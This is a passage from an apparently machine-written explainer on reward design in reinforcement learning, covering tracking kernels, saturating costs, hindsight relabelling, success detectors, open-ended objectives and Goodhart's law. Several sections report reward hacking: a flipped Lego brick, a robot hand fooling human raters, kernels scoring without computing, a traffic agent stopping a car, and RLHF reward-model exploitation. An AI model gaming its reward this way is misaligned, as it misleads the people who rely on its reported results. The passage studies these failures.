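The last two rows matter most to a learning algorithm because it improves a policy by finding changes that raise the score. Under the quadratic cost, reducing the large error by 0.1 m/s raises the score 13 times as much as reducing the small error by the same amount. Under the kernel, the same reduction raises the score about 250,000 times as much near the target as far from it, so a robot that is 2 m/s off gets practically no information about which way to change.

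Large errors also dominate a quadratic total. If a robot walks for ten seconds at 50 time steps a second, its error might be 2 m/s during a stumble lasting a fifth of a second and 0.1 m/s the rest of the time. The stumble takes up 2 per cent of the time steps but accounts for 89 per cent of the quadratic cost. Under the kernel, it accounts for about a third of the lost reward, so improving the ordinary walking can still raise the reward substantially.

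PILCO learns a model of the machine, uses it to predict a whole run and the uncertainty of that prediction, and adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015), a later account of PILCO, explains that the method uses a saturating cost because its predictions are very uncertain early in learning. A quadratic cost would then depend mostly on the worst predicted deviation, where the model is least useful.

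The saturating cost also makes the robot explore, as its designers intended, because a cap on returns can change which risks are worth taking. Suppose PILCO predicts that one policy will leave a pendulum's tip 1 metre from its target, give or take 0.1 metres, and that another will leave it 1 metre away, give or take 0.5. The expected squared distances are 1.01 and 1.25, so a quadratic cost favours the predictable policy. With a saturating cost of width 0.25 metres, the expected costs are 0.999 and 0.910, which favours the uncertain policy because its worst outcomes cost no more than the average one and it has some chance of landing near the target. Trying that policy then produces data where the model was poor. When both predictions centre on the target, the expected costs are 0.07 and 0.55, which favours the predictable policy.

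Apart from a factor of $\sqrt 2$ in the width, the saturating cost and the kernel are the same curve, one of them upside down. The difference matters when a fall ends the episode, because step costs can then make falling pay. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that this happened early in training with a cost that grew with the error. The researchers switched to a bell-shaped curve,

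$$K(e) = -\frac{1}{e^{\,e}+2+e^{-e}},$$

where the $e$ being raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718. As a cost, it runs from −0.25 for no error to almost 0 for a large one. They add that a Gaussian or any other bell-shaped curve would serve as well.

### Choosing the width and the weight

The width determines how large the error can be before the reward becomes negligible. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a width of 1, which gives a reward of 0.37 at an error of 1 m/s. *PDM* (2026), which teaches legged robots partly by imitation, uses a width of about 0.45 for walking on flat ground, which gives 0.007 at the same error. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) does not square the error. Its reward, $\exp(-|e|)$, falls slowly enough to give 0.14 at an error of 2 m/s. The curve also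 has a sharp point at zero, so removing the last few centimetres per second of error raises the reward at least as much as removing the same amount from a larger error.

*PDM* treats even a forward flip as a tracking task. It gives the robot a target pitch angle that changes over time and uses the same kind of kernel to reward it for matching that angle at each moment, so the robot loses reward if it turns faster than the schedule.

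Nearly all these designs combine a tracking reward with penalties. The Solo12 reward has one positive term, for following the commanded velocity, and several weighted penalties that keep the motion natural enough to run on the real robot. *Kamino* gives up to 5 per step for matching the commanded horizontal velocity and deducts twice the square of the vertical velocity, among other terms. The total reward is therefore bounded above but not below, and the penalties make the best policy track the command less than perfectly.

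A hypothetical effort penalty shows how the choice of curve affects this. If the penalty is 0.5 for every metre per second of speed, the robot does best by moving slightly slower than commanded. The best lag is 0.25 m/s under $-e^2$ and 0.06 m/s under a kernel of width 0.5. At a commanded speed of 3 m/s, keeping up would incur an effort penalty of about 1.5. The kernel reward is at most 1, so the best policy under the kernel is to stand still. Under $-e^2$, standing still would incur a penalty of 9, so the robot would run.

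*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) compared the two curves on the four-legged robot Raibo. The robot followed velocity commands less well when trained with a quadratic tracking reward than with an exponential kernel. Changing to the kernel, with new weights, closed the gap at a similar torque. The paper attributes this to the kernel's steeper slope near zero error. However, a kernel of width 1 is no steeper there than $e^2$ at equal weight, and in the invented example it would give a lag of 0.27 m/s, slightly worse than the quadratic, so the benefit must come from the weights. A designer can safely give a kernel a very large weight because the loss from a bad error cannot exceed that weight, whereas a heavily weighted quadratic would outweigh all the other reward terms whenever the robot stumbled.

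The same paper replaces most of the penalties with *constraints*, which are limits the trained policy must stay within. A penalty on joint torque always favours less torque, so the designer has to find a weight that balances it against speed. To set a constraint, the designer instead specifies the acceptable torque in physical units, and the policy earns no extra reward for staying further below it. The training algorithm then maximises the remaining reward within these limits. Several robots of different builds learned to cross difficult terrain this way, and the engineers had only one reward weight left to tune.

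*Adversarial Motion Priors* removes the penalties in another way, by training a second network to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones. The robot earns reward for movements that the network cannot distinguish from the recordings, so the designer writes only the velocity terms.

### Running fast, fast enough or on command

The simulated Half-Cheetah in Gym, a widely used library of test tasks, earns its forward speed at every step, minus a small charge for motor effort. The charge is at most 0.6 per step, which hardly matters at 10 m/s, so the objective is open-ended in speed. Researchers at DeepMind built a similar cheetah into a set of benchmark tasks with a different reward. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a function called *tolerance* returns 1 when a quantity lies inside a chosen interval. Outside it, the value drops to 0 at once or falls off over a margin that the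 designer sets. In the default version of the gradual fall, a value at distance $d$ outside the interval, with a margin of $m$, scores

$$0.1^{(d/m)^2},$$

which is 0.1 at the edge of the margin, the same score that Tracey and colleagues gave to their "bad" error in plasma control.

For the running cheetah, *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the interval as 10 m/s and above. The reward in this task falls off linearly below that interval, so it is a tenth of the speed until it reaches 1. The table compares this reward with Gym's reward, without its effort term, and with a kernel of width 0.5 centered on a commanded speed of 3 m/s.

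| Speed (m/s) | As fast as possible | Control Suite | Command of 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Each column suits a different purpose. Rewarding speed without limit tests how fast an algorithm can make the body move. Rewarding a commanded speed produces a robot that someone can steer. *Adversarial Motion Priors* reports a high degree of control over the robot's movement, with a gait that changes with the commanded speed. The Control Suite's reward is in between, because it increases with speed up to 10 m/s and then stays constant.

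To make scores comparable, every task in the suite gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, except for a textbook linear system with a quadratic cost. Learning curves for the other tasks therefore fit on the same axis from 0 to 1,000. Averages and products of tolerance terms also stay between 0 and 1, so requirements are easy to combine. For example, the walking task multiplies a term for torso height by a term for speed, so a robot that moves at the right speed while on the floor receives little reward. None of these tasks has a terminal state, so a robot cannot gain by ending the run early. According to *dm_control* (2020), researchers are also not meant to modify the tasks, so that results stay comparable.

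In Gym, by contrast, it makes no sense to average a return of 12,000 on Half-Cheetah with a return of 3,000 on Hopper. But even on a shared scale, equal returns do not imply equal skill. A return of 500 might come from a cheetah that averages 5 m/s or from a robot that balances perfectly for half of the episode. The cap on rewards also hides progress, since cheetahs running at 11 and 15 m/s receive the same return.

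A cap on the speed reward does not constrain how the robot runs. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a Half-Cheetah that had learned to run on its back. At 10 m/s, that gait would also earn the full capped reward. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) trains Half-Cheetah with a reward that rules out this gait through a posture requirement. The speed term saturates at 10, and a second tolerance term multiplies it by 0 if the body tilts more than 0.35 radians, or about 20 degrees.

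*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds an effort penalty to Control Suite tasks, equal to the sum of the sizes of all the actions. If the penalty and the task reward had equal weight, the cheetah would lose 6 per step with its six motors at full effort and earn at most 1, so it would do better to lie still. The paper addresses this with a two-stage curriculum, in which the robot learns the task before the penalty is added.

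### Learning from failed attempts

For a robot arm, a designer can often state the success criterion in one line, such as "the puck is within 5 centimetres of the mark". As in other tasks with sparse rewards, an untrained arm almost never meets the criterion and so learns nothing. Rewarding closeness to the goal can lead the arm to stop short of it, and Veviurko and colleagues point out that preventing this requires estimating the discounted return from many positions.

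*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *hindsight relabelling*, which keeps the sparse reward but lets the agent learn more from failed attempts.

1. The policy receives the goal as an input, along with its observations.
2. The arm tries to push the puck to point A, misses, and leaves it at point B. Every step earns −1.
3. The algorithm stores the attempt. It also stores a copy in which the goal is B, and recalculates the rewards. In the copy, the arm succeeded, and the final step earns 0.
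4. Training uses both versions.

The copy is valid evidence because the same actions would have moved the puck in the same way whatever goal the arm had been given. Q-learning and similar algorithms can use it because they can learn about one goal from actions the agent chose for another. As the network learns to reach many accidental goals, it becomes better at reaching the intended ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, flipping one bit at a time in a string until it matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so random flipping almost never reaches the target. A standard algorithm failed beyond 13 bits, but with relabelling it succeeded with 50. They then trained a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects. It learned all three tasks with relabelling and none reliably without it. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place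 policy succeeded in two of five attempts, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the simulated observations.

In "Hindsight Experience Replay", the robot arm failed at every task when it was rewarded for closeness to the goal instead of success, even with relabelling. The paper suggests that the closeness reward was too different from the actual success test. The closeness reward also punished a clumsy arm for moving the object the wrong way, which can teach the arm not to touch the object at all.

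Relabelling a failed attempt as a success requires a goal that can be changed to match the outcome. If a puck misses its target, the place it reached can be treated as the target instead. An arm rewarded for throwing as far as possible has no target to change, so no throw counts as a failure that could be relabelled as a success.

### The brick that turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. They gave partial rewards for intermediate steps, including lifting the brick. In one version, they measured lifting by the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm learned to turn the brick upside down, which raised that face without lifting the brick off the table.

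The reward for lifting the brick had a limit, but the limit did not help because the designers had measured the height of the wrong point, the brick's bottom face. A badly chosen limit can even make the problem worse. Suppose the brick is 3 centimetres tall and the reward stops rising once the bottom face is 2 centimetres up. Turning the brick over then earns the full reward, and lifting it earns nothing more. If the reward stops rising at 10 centimetres instead, turning the brick over earns less than a third of it, and only a real lift earns the rest. A higher limit would have worked here, as would a test that the whole brick was clear of the table.

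### Detecting success

A robot in a kitchen has only its cameras, so a person or a program has to judge from the images whether the task is done. A *success detector* is a network that makes this judgment, and its output can serve as the reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), train a small detector for each task from example images of success and failure. The robot then practises on the real task, receiving a reward of 1 when the detector detects success, while a person steps in to correct it. The robots reached near-perfect success rates on tasks such as assembling furniture and inserting computer parts after one to two and a half hours of practice. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained only to imitate people and worked 1.8 times as fast.

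*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to train a network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, so each task doesn't need its own detector. A low prediction counts as success, and the reward for each step is the amount by which the prediction falls. Moving back and forth therefore adds no reward overall, as with the plasma's height on EXL-50U.

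By 2026, general-purpose models included success detection. Google DeepMind (2026) lists it, along with pointing and counting, among the improvements in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that interprets scenes for robots. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the next version assesses success from video instead of still images, so it can detect failures during a task.

A detector's mistakes become part of the objective. Suppose one policy completes the task 60 per cent of the time, and another never does but fools the detector 80 per cent of the time. Training favours the second. People can be fooled in the same way. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that people trained by comparing video clips. That reward also had a clear maximum, but the hand learned to hover in front of the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping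 the object behind it.

### Success and time to completion

Many current robot arms run on a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such models first learn by imitating people who operate the robot by remote control. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, then improved one by reinforcement learning on real robots. They work at the company Physical Intelligence, and wanted a reward that would fit any task:

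$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the task succeeded,}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed,}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

People rate each attempt on several measures of quality, and these ratings determine a single label of success or failure. A second network learns from the labelled attempts to predict the return from any point, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. If an action leads to an outcome that is better than this network predicted by more than a set threshold, it is labelled "Advantage: positive" in the training data. Other actions are labelled "Advantage: negative", except for human corrections, which are always labelled positive. The model learns to imitate all of the data, good and bad, with these advantage labels attached. When it controls the robot, it always receives the positive label.

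| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | Over 90% success; 50% more items per hour after two rounds |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 s | Below 90% success; more than twice as many per hour |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Over 90% success; more than twice as many per hour |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many per hour after two rounds |
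| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s | 97% success |

Practice also cut the failure rate roughly in half on the shirt and espresso tasks. In the last task, the shirt started in a position from which the earlier model often folded it with the collar down. Amin and colleagues added the collar's position to the success criterion, and two rounds of 600 attempts nearly eliminated the mistake without any new demonstrations. As with the plasma controller that left its plasma squat, training does not reward a folding robot for getting a detail right until the designer specifies it.

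Success rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, but this reward also rewards speed. In the T-shirt task, the first round of practice raised the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly made the robot faster. The maximum return of 0 would require finishing instantly, so a quicker success always scores higher. The objective is therefore bounded above but open-ended in speed. $C_{\text{fail}}$ determines how much risk the robot should take to go faster. If it were 10,000, reducing the failure rate by one percentage point would justify about 100 extra steps on average, or two seconds on a robot that acts 50 times a second. The time limits also encourage speed, since most of the failures in box assembly came from running out of time.

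### Rewards written by language models

An engineer needs many attempts to write and tune a reward, and a language model can now make those attempts instead. Later work has followed the method of *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a sentence describing the goal. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions as code, and a standard algorithm trained a policy with each. GPT-4 then received a written summary of how the best candidate had done, including how each of its terms changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, *Eureka* kept the best reward. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent.

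A person still chose the measure of "best". For a hand turning an object, the measure was whether the object reached the target orientation, which the hand can fully achieve. For a simulated ant and a humanoid, it was the distance covered, which is open-ended. The language model might well add a saturating term to the reward for an open-ended task, but the search keeps that term only if it makes the robot go further. A limit in the human-written measure therefore matters more than one in the generated reward.

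### A success rate on a production line

Outside the laboratory, users judge a robot by how often it does its job, whatever reward it was trained with. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November 2026. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, humanoid robots running the model worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model tracked the overall job while another controlled the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

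In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, Google DeepMind reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than its earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and speeds 20 to 30 per cent higher. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0 to 93 per cent for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

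A success rate is easy to compare and has an obvious maximum, but its meaning depends on what counts as one attempt. If the 96 per cent applies to single brackets, a robot filling a container with ten of them would get all ten right only 66 per cent of the time. If it applies to whole containers, the robot places single brackets much more accurately than 96 per cent. The rate is also less certain when there are fewer attempts. With 24 successes in 25, the true rate could plausibly be about 80 to nearly 100 per cent, while 960 in 1,000 would put it between 95 and 97. 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took, or the pace of the line. A factory needs the last two because a robot that places every bracket correctly can still be too slow for the line.

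## What open-ended objectives are for and how they fail

Unlike a robot's success rate, which cannot rise above 100 per cent, the number of items it handles in an hour could always be higher, as could the speed of a computer program or the profit of a business. A designer who wants to maximise such a quantity can use it directly as the reward, and some researchers expect the most capable future systems to learn from rewards of this kind.

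### The case for having no maximum

To set a target, the designer must guess what the machine can achieve. In the plasma experiments by Seo and colleagues, one pressure target proved too high and another needlessly low. Data centre cooling presents the same difficulty, because nobody knows the minimum energy it requires. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent from reinforcement learning in a working data centre, a figure an engineer could hardly have predicted. Such results are still rare, and a review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), finds that evidence from real installations has not kept up with the algorithms. The designer still has to limit the temperature, because a reward based only on saving energy would be highest with the cooling switched off.

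A reward with a maximum also stops guiding the agent once the agent reaches it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a simple version of this for programs that AI agents repeatedly revise. If a quality score cannot exceed 1 and the first draft scores 0.6, later gains can total at most 0.4, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero. The proof does not apply to an open-ended objective, because it has no fixed maximum. Steady gains are then possible but not guaranteed, since the agent may still run out of improvements it can find.

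Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for open-ended objectives in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that when a human expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen the result, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They would instead reward the agent for the measured consequences of its actions. A cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their many suggested rewards include profit, speed, crop yields and energy consumption, as well as tensile strength for an agent looking for stronger materials.

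The ceiling they object to is the limit of the expert's knowledge, not a maximum in the reward formula. Their list also includes exam results and error rates, which both have a best possible value. They cite AlphaZero's new strategies for chess and Go as proof of what learning from experience can do, and AlphaZero learned from wins and losses, where a win is the best possible result. Their argument therefore supports measured outcomes over opinions, but it supports open-ended rewards only where the outcome has no known best value.

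Sutton, Silver and two co-authors had earlier proposed in "Reward is enough" (2021) that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities, as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises it. They reasoned that even a simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world. The 2025 essay concedes that an agent with one fixed reward does not seem like something users could steer towards whatever they want. It proposes a learned reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit each user's goal and changes in response to the user's feedback.

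*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions researchers' tendency to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, as when a program reaches optimal play at backgammon. The paper recommends also studying agents that keep adapting, though it leaves open how to evaluate them when there is no optimal solution to compare them with. Continual learning doesn't require an open-ended reward. The heater with the squared-error reward would have to keep learning in a house whose insulation was wearing out, even though its reward could never exceed zero.

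### Faster programs with no target speed

Open-ended rewards suit programs for graphics processors well, because a computer can check a program's answers and measure its speed. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that a reward equal to the speedup also distinguishes good programs from better ones, which a pass-or-fail reward cannot do.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on one problem at a time. For a *kernel*, a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, the reward was 1 divided by the running time, or 0 if the program failed its validity checks. Training took 50 rounds of 512 attempts and cost about $500. On a task from a public competition, the model's best kernel ran in 2,198 microseconds on one type of processor, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.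 On a newer processor, the model's best kernel took 1,161 microseconds and the best human entry took 1,371.

They had to change the usual objective to get there. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but someone who wants a fast kernel needs only one good attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximised

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

which gives high rewards extra weight and comes closer to rewarding only the best attempt as $\beta$ grows. Suppose one approach always earns 1, while another earns 1.2 one time in ten and otherwise fails. The averages are 1 and 0.12, so ordinary training settles on the first. In 512 attempts, though, the second will almost certainly produce the faster program, and $J_\beta$ prefers it once $\beta$ exceeds about 11.5. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, so they adjusted it as they went.

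Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, had a bounded score available and decided against it. Their system at Amazon does no training. A fixed language model writes kernels, tests them and builds on earlier attempts. The benchmark they entered scores a kernel by

$$S = \frac{t_b - t_{\text{min}}}{(t_k - t_{\text{min}}) + (t_b - t_{\text{min}})},$$

where $t_k$ is the kernel's running time, $t_b$ is the time of a standard version and $t_{\text{min}}$ is the least time the hardware allows. The table shows a case with a standard time of 10 milliseconds and a hardware limit of 1.

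| Running time (ms) | Speedup | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 1.25 | 8 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

Qu and colleagues used the speedup to guide the search because the bounded score "flattens out at high speedups". Going from 4 times to 8 times as fast doubles the speedup but adds only 0.12 to the score. For a single input size, the two measures rank kernels in the same order. They differ in how much an improvement counts when a kernel is already fast, and in how they weigh speed on one input size against speed on another.

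Over 209 problems, the resulting kernels averaged 4.4 times the speed of the standard versions. Between 73 and 85 per cent of the rise in the bounded score came in the first 15 per cent of the run. Part of the later slowdown must come from the score itself, because each further doubling of speed raises it by less.

The choice among open-ended rewards also affects results. *DRTriton* (2026) trained a small language model to write kernels, using several speed rewards with no maximum. With a reward proportional to the speedup, 32.0 per cent of the kernels were correct and 3.1 per cent were faster than the reference version. With the logarithm of the speedup, the figures were 42.3 and 18.6 per cent. This is probably because the logarithm adds the same reward for every doubling of speed, which keeps a few very fast kernels from dominating training the way a robot's stumble dominates a quadratic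 cost.

Measured speed is only useful if the kernel computes the correct result. The search by Qu and colleagues found ways to score without doing the required computation, and they had to add checks during the run to catch them. The benchmark paper reports that 14.5 per cent of its agents' submissions were flagged and rejected for the same reason. In a subtler case, one kernel passed the official tests on every input size but overflowed on extreme values. When Qu and colleagues replaced it with one that did not, the speedup on that problem dropped from 1.62 to 0.48, which is slower than the standard version.

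### How a proxy parts from the goal

A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of what they want. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the proxy and performance on the actual goal typically improve together at first, and then performance on the goal gets worse as the proxy continues to rise.

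Imagine a warehouse robot that earns 1 for each item it moves. Its owner gains 1 from every item that arrives intact and loses 4 on every item that breaks. The robot breaks more when it hurries, so that at $n$ items an hour it breaks a fraction $n/1000$ of them. The owner's gain per hour is then

$$n\left(1 - \frac{n}{1000}\right) - 4n\cdot\frac{n}{1000} = n - \frac{n^2}{200}.$$

| Items moved per hour (the proxy) | Items broken | Owner's gain |
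|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 40 | 0 |
| 250 | 62.5 | −62.5 |

Training on the proxy does what the owner needs until the robot reaches 100 items an hour. Beyond that rate, each increase in the robot's score makes the owner worse off, and the owner cannot identify this threshold from the score.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn with geometry. They describe a policy $\pi$ by the list of numbers $\eta^\pi(s,a)$, which record how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the rewards as weights:

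$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

Each policy is thus a point in space. With finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function defines one fixed direction in which the return rises fastest. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the solid, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true return rises until the policy meets the face, but it can fall as the policy moves along the face.

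A walk across a field has the same geometry. The walker's instruction is to get as far north as possible, but the owner wants progress in a direction 60 degrees east of north. After 1 kilometre, the walker meets a wall running north-west and follows it.

| Position | Progress north (the proxy) | Progress in the owner's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 km along the wall | 1.71 | 0.24 |
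| 2 km along the wall | 2.41 | −0.02 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$, and the designer stops at the first $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert .$$

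The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved, and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, leaving out any part that affects all policies equally. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

In the field, the arrow has length 1, which is more than $\sin 60°$, or 0.87. Each kilometre along the wall brings only 0.71 kilometres of progress north, which is less than 0.87, so the rule stops the walker at the wall. The wall turns the path 45 degrees to one side of north, and the owner's direction might be 60 degrees to the other side. The two would then be 105 degrees apart, more than a right angle, so following the wall could undo progress in the owner's direction. With a limit of 40 degrees instead of 60, they would be at most 85 degrees apart, and the walker could safely continue.

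The rule uses the size of the angle but not which side it lies on. If the owner's direction were 60 degrees *west* of north, each kilometre along the wall would gain 0.97 kilometres, and stopping would forfeit that gain. Karwowski and colleagues generated many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states) and trained on the proxy with increasing intensity. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

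The rule is only as good as the designer's estimate of $\theta$. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the turning point in advance, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between what they want and what they reward. The paper concludes that developers must limit how far they optimise such systems. The argument is weaker for a warehouse robot, whose owner can count the broken items from time to time and stop optimising when the losses start to grow. Karwowski and colleagues likewise suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive checks of the true reward.

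### More capable agents and sudden turns

Checks of this kind work best when the true return falls gradually, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that it does not always do so. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained neural networks of widely different sizes on them. With five of the proxies, the true return fell as agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different strategy.

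In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that it never slowed the others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that all 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second if the car merges, and that the other 19 drive at 22 if it stays put. Stopping the car then raises the average speed to 20.9, but that car never completes its journey.

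Greater ability helped in the Atari game. Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks survived longer and scored more points. These networks were small by current standards, but the kernel search by Qu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model of 2026, and found reward hacks even though the model had no training on the speedup reward.

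Silver and Sutton propose correcting bad proxies along the way. They suggest that the machine in the well-known thought experiment, which makes as many paperclips as possible, could have its reward function changed in response to human concern before paperclips use up the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Correction depends on people noticing the problem in time, and an abrupt change of strategy like the one on the slip road leaves them less time.

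### What a cap can change

Adding a maximum to the warehouse robot's reward can help, but how much depends on where the cap is set. If the robot earns nothing for items beyond 100 an hour, it has no reason to go faster, and the owner gets the full 50. The owner gets nothing if the cap is 200, and 32 if it is 40.

If a better gripper halves the breakages, the owner's gain becomes $n - n^2/400$, which reaches its maximum of 100 at 200 items an hour. A robot capped at 100 items an hour produces a gain of only 75. A reward of 1 for each intact item and a penalty of 4 for each broken one would have led to the best speed with either gripper. That reward is open-ended, since each additional intact item increases it, and it does no damage because it measures what the owner wants.

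A cap cannot fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing, which was also the problem with the upturned Lego brick. Suppose the owner counts items with a barcode scanner, and the robot learns to pass one item back and forth under it 300 times an hour. Without a cap, this trick earns 300, while moving 100 items earns 100. With a cap of 100, both earn 100. The cap removes the trick's advantage but gives the robot no reason to move items instead, and the trick is probably easier to learn. If the robot could move only 80 items an hour, the trick would still earn more.

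The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues also rule out the lack of a maximum return as the general cause of failure. All their rewards lay between −5 and 1, and all their discount factors were below 1, so every proxy had a highest possible return that some policy achieved. Training towards the proxy still reduced the true return in about a fifth of the cases.

The best evidence that limits on a reward can help comes from language models. Developers often train these on the score of a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming that score. Their preferred reward is

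$$r' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r$ is the score of the model's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the score of a reference answer. An answer as good as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher earns 0.993. Fu and colleagues then had another language model compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training, with a correction for length.

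| Reward in training | Share of comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| The formula above | 70.8 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the average score, so the upper limit rises as training pushes scores up. A fixed ceiling on the score did reduce the hacking, and a lower ceiling worked better than a higher one.

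Like the earlier reward $1-e^{-x}$, the winning formula is both bounded and open-ended, but the incentive to improve shrinks as the score rises. One more point adds 0.23 to the reward when the answer is level with the reference and only 0.004 when it is already 5 points ahead. Training also penalized the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, so at some point the gain from a higher score no longer outweighed the penalty. The formula helped less with a training algorithm that does not learn to predict future rewards. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the improvement came from making those predictions more stable.

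Where the curve rose also mattered. Fu and colleagues tried a version that stayed nearly flat until around 3 points, then rose steeply. The model learned slowly at first and still began to exploit the reward model later in training.

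## Winning and scoring in games

Many games have both a result and a score, and a designer can reward either one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the player with more points at the end wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so any win is the best possible result. In many games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, the player tries to collect as many points as possible before running out of lives.

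### Winning by half a point

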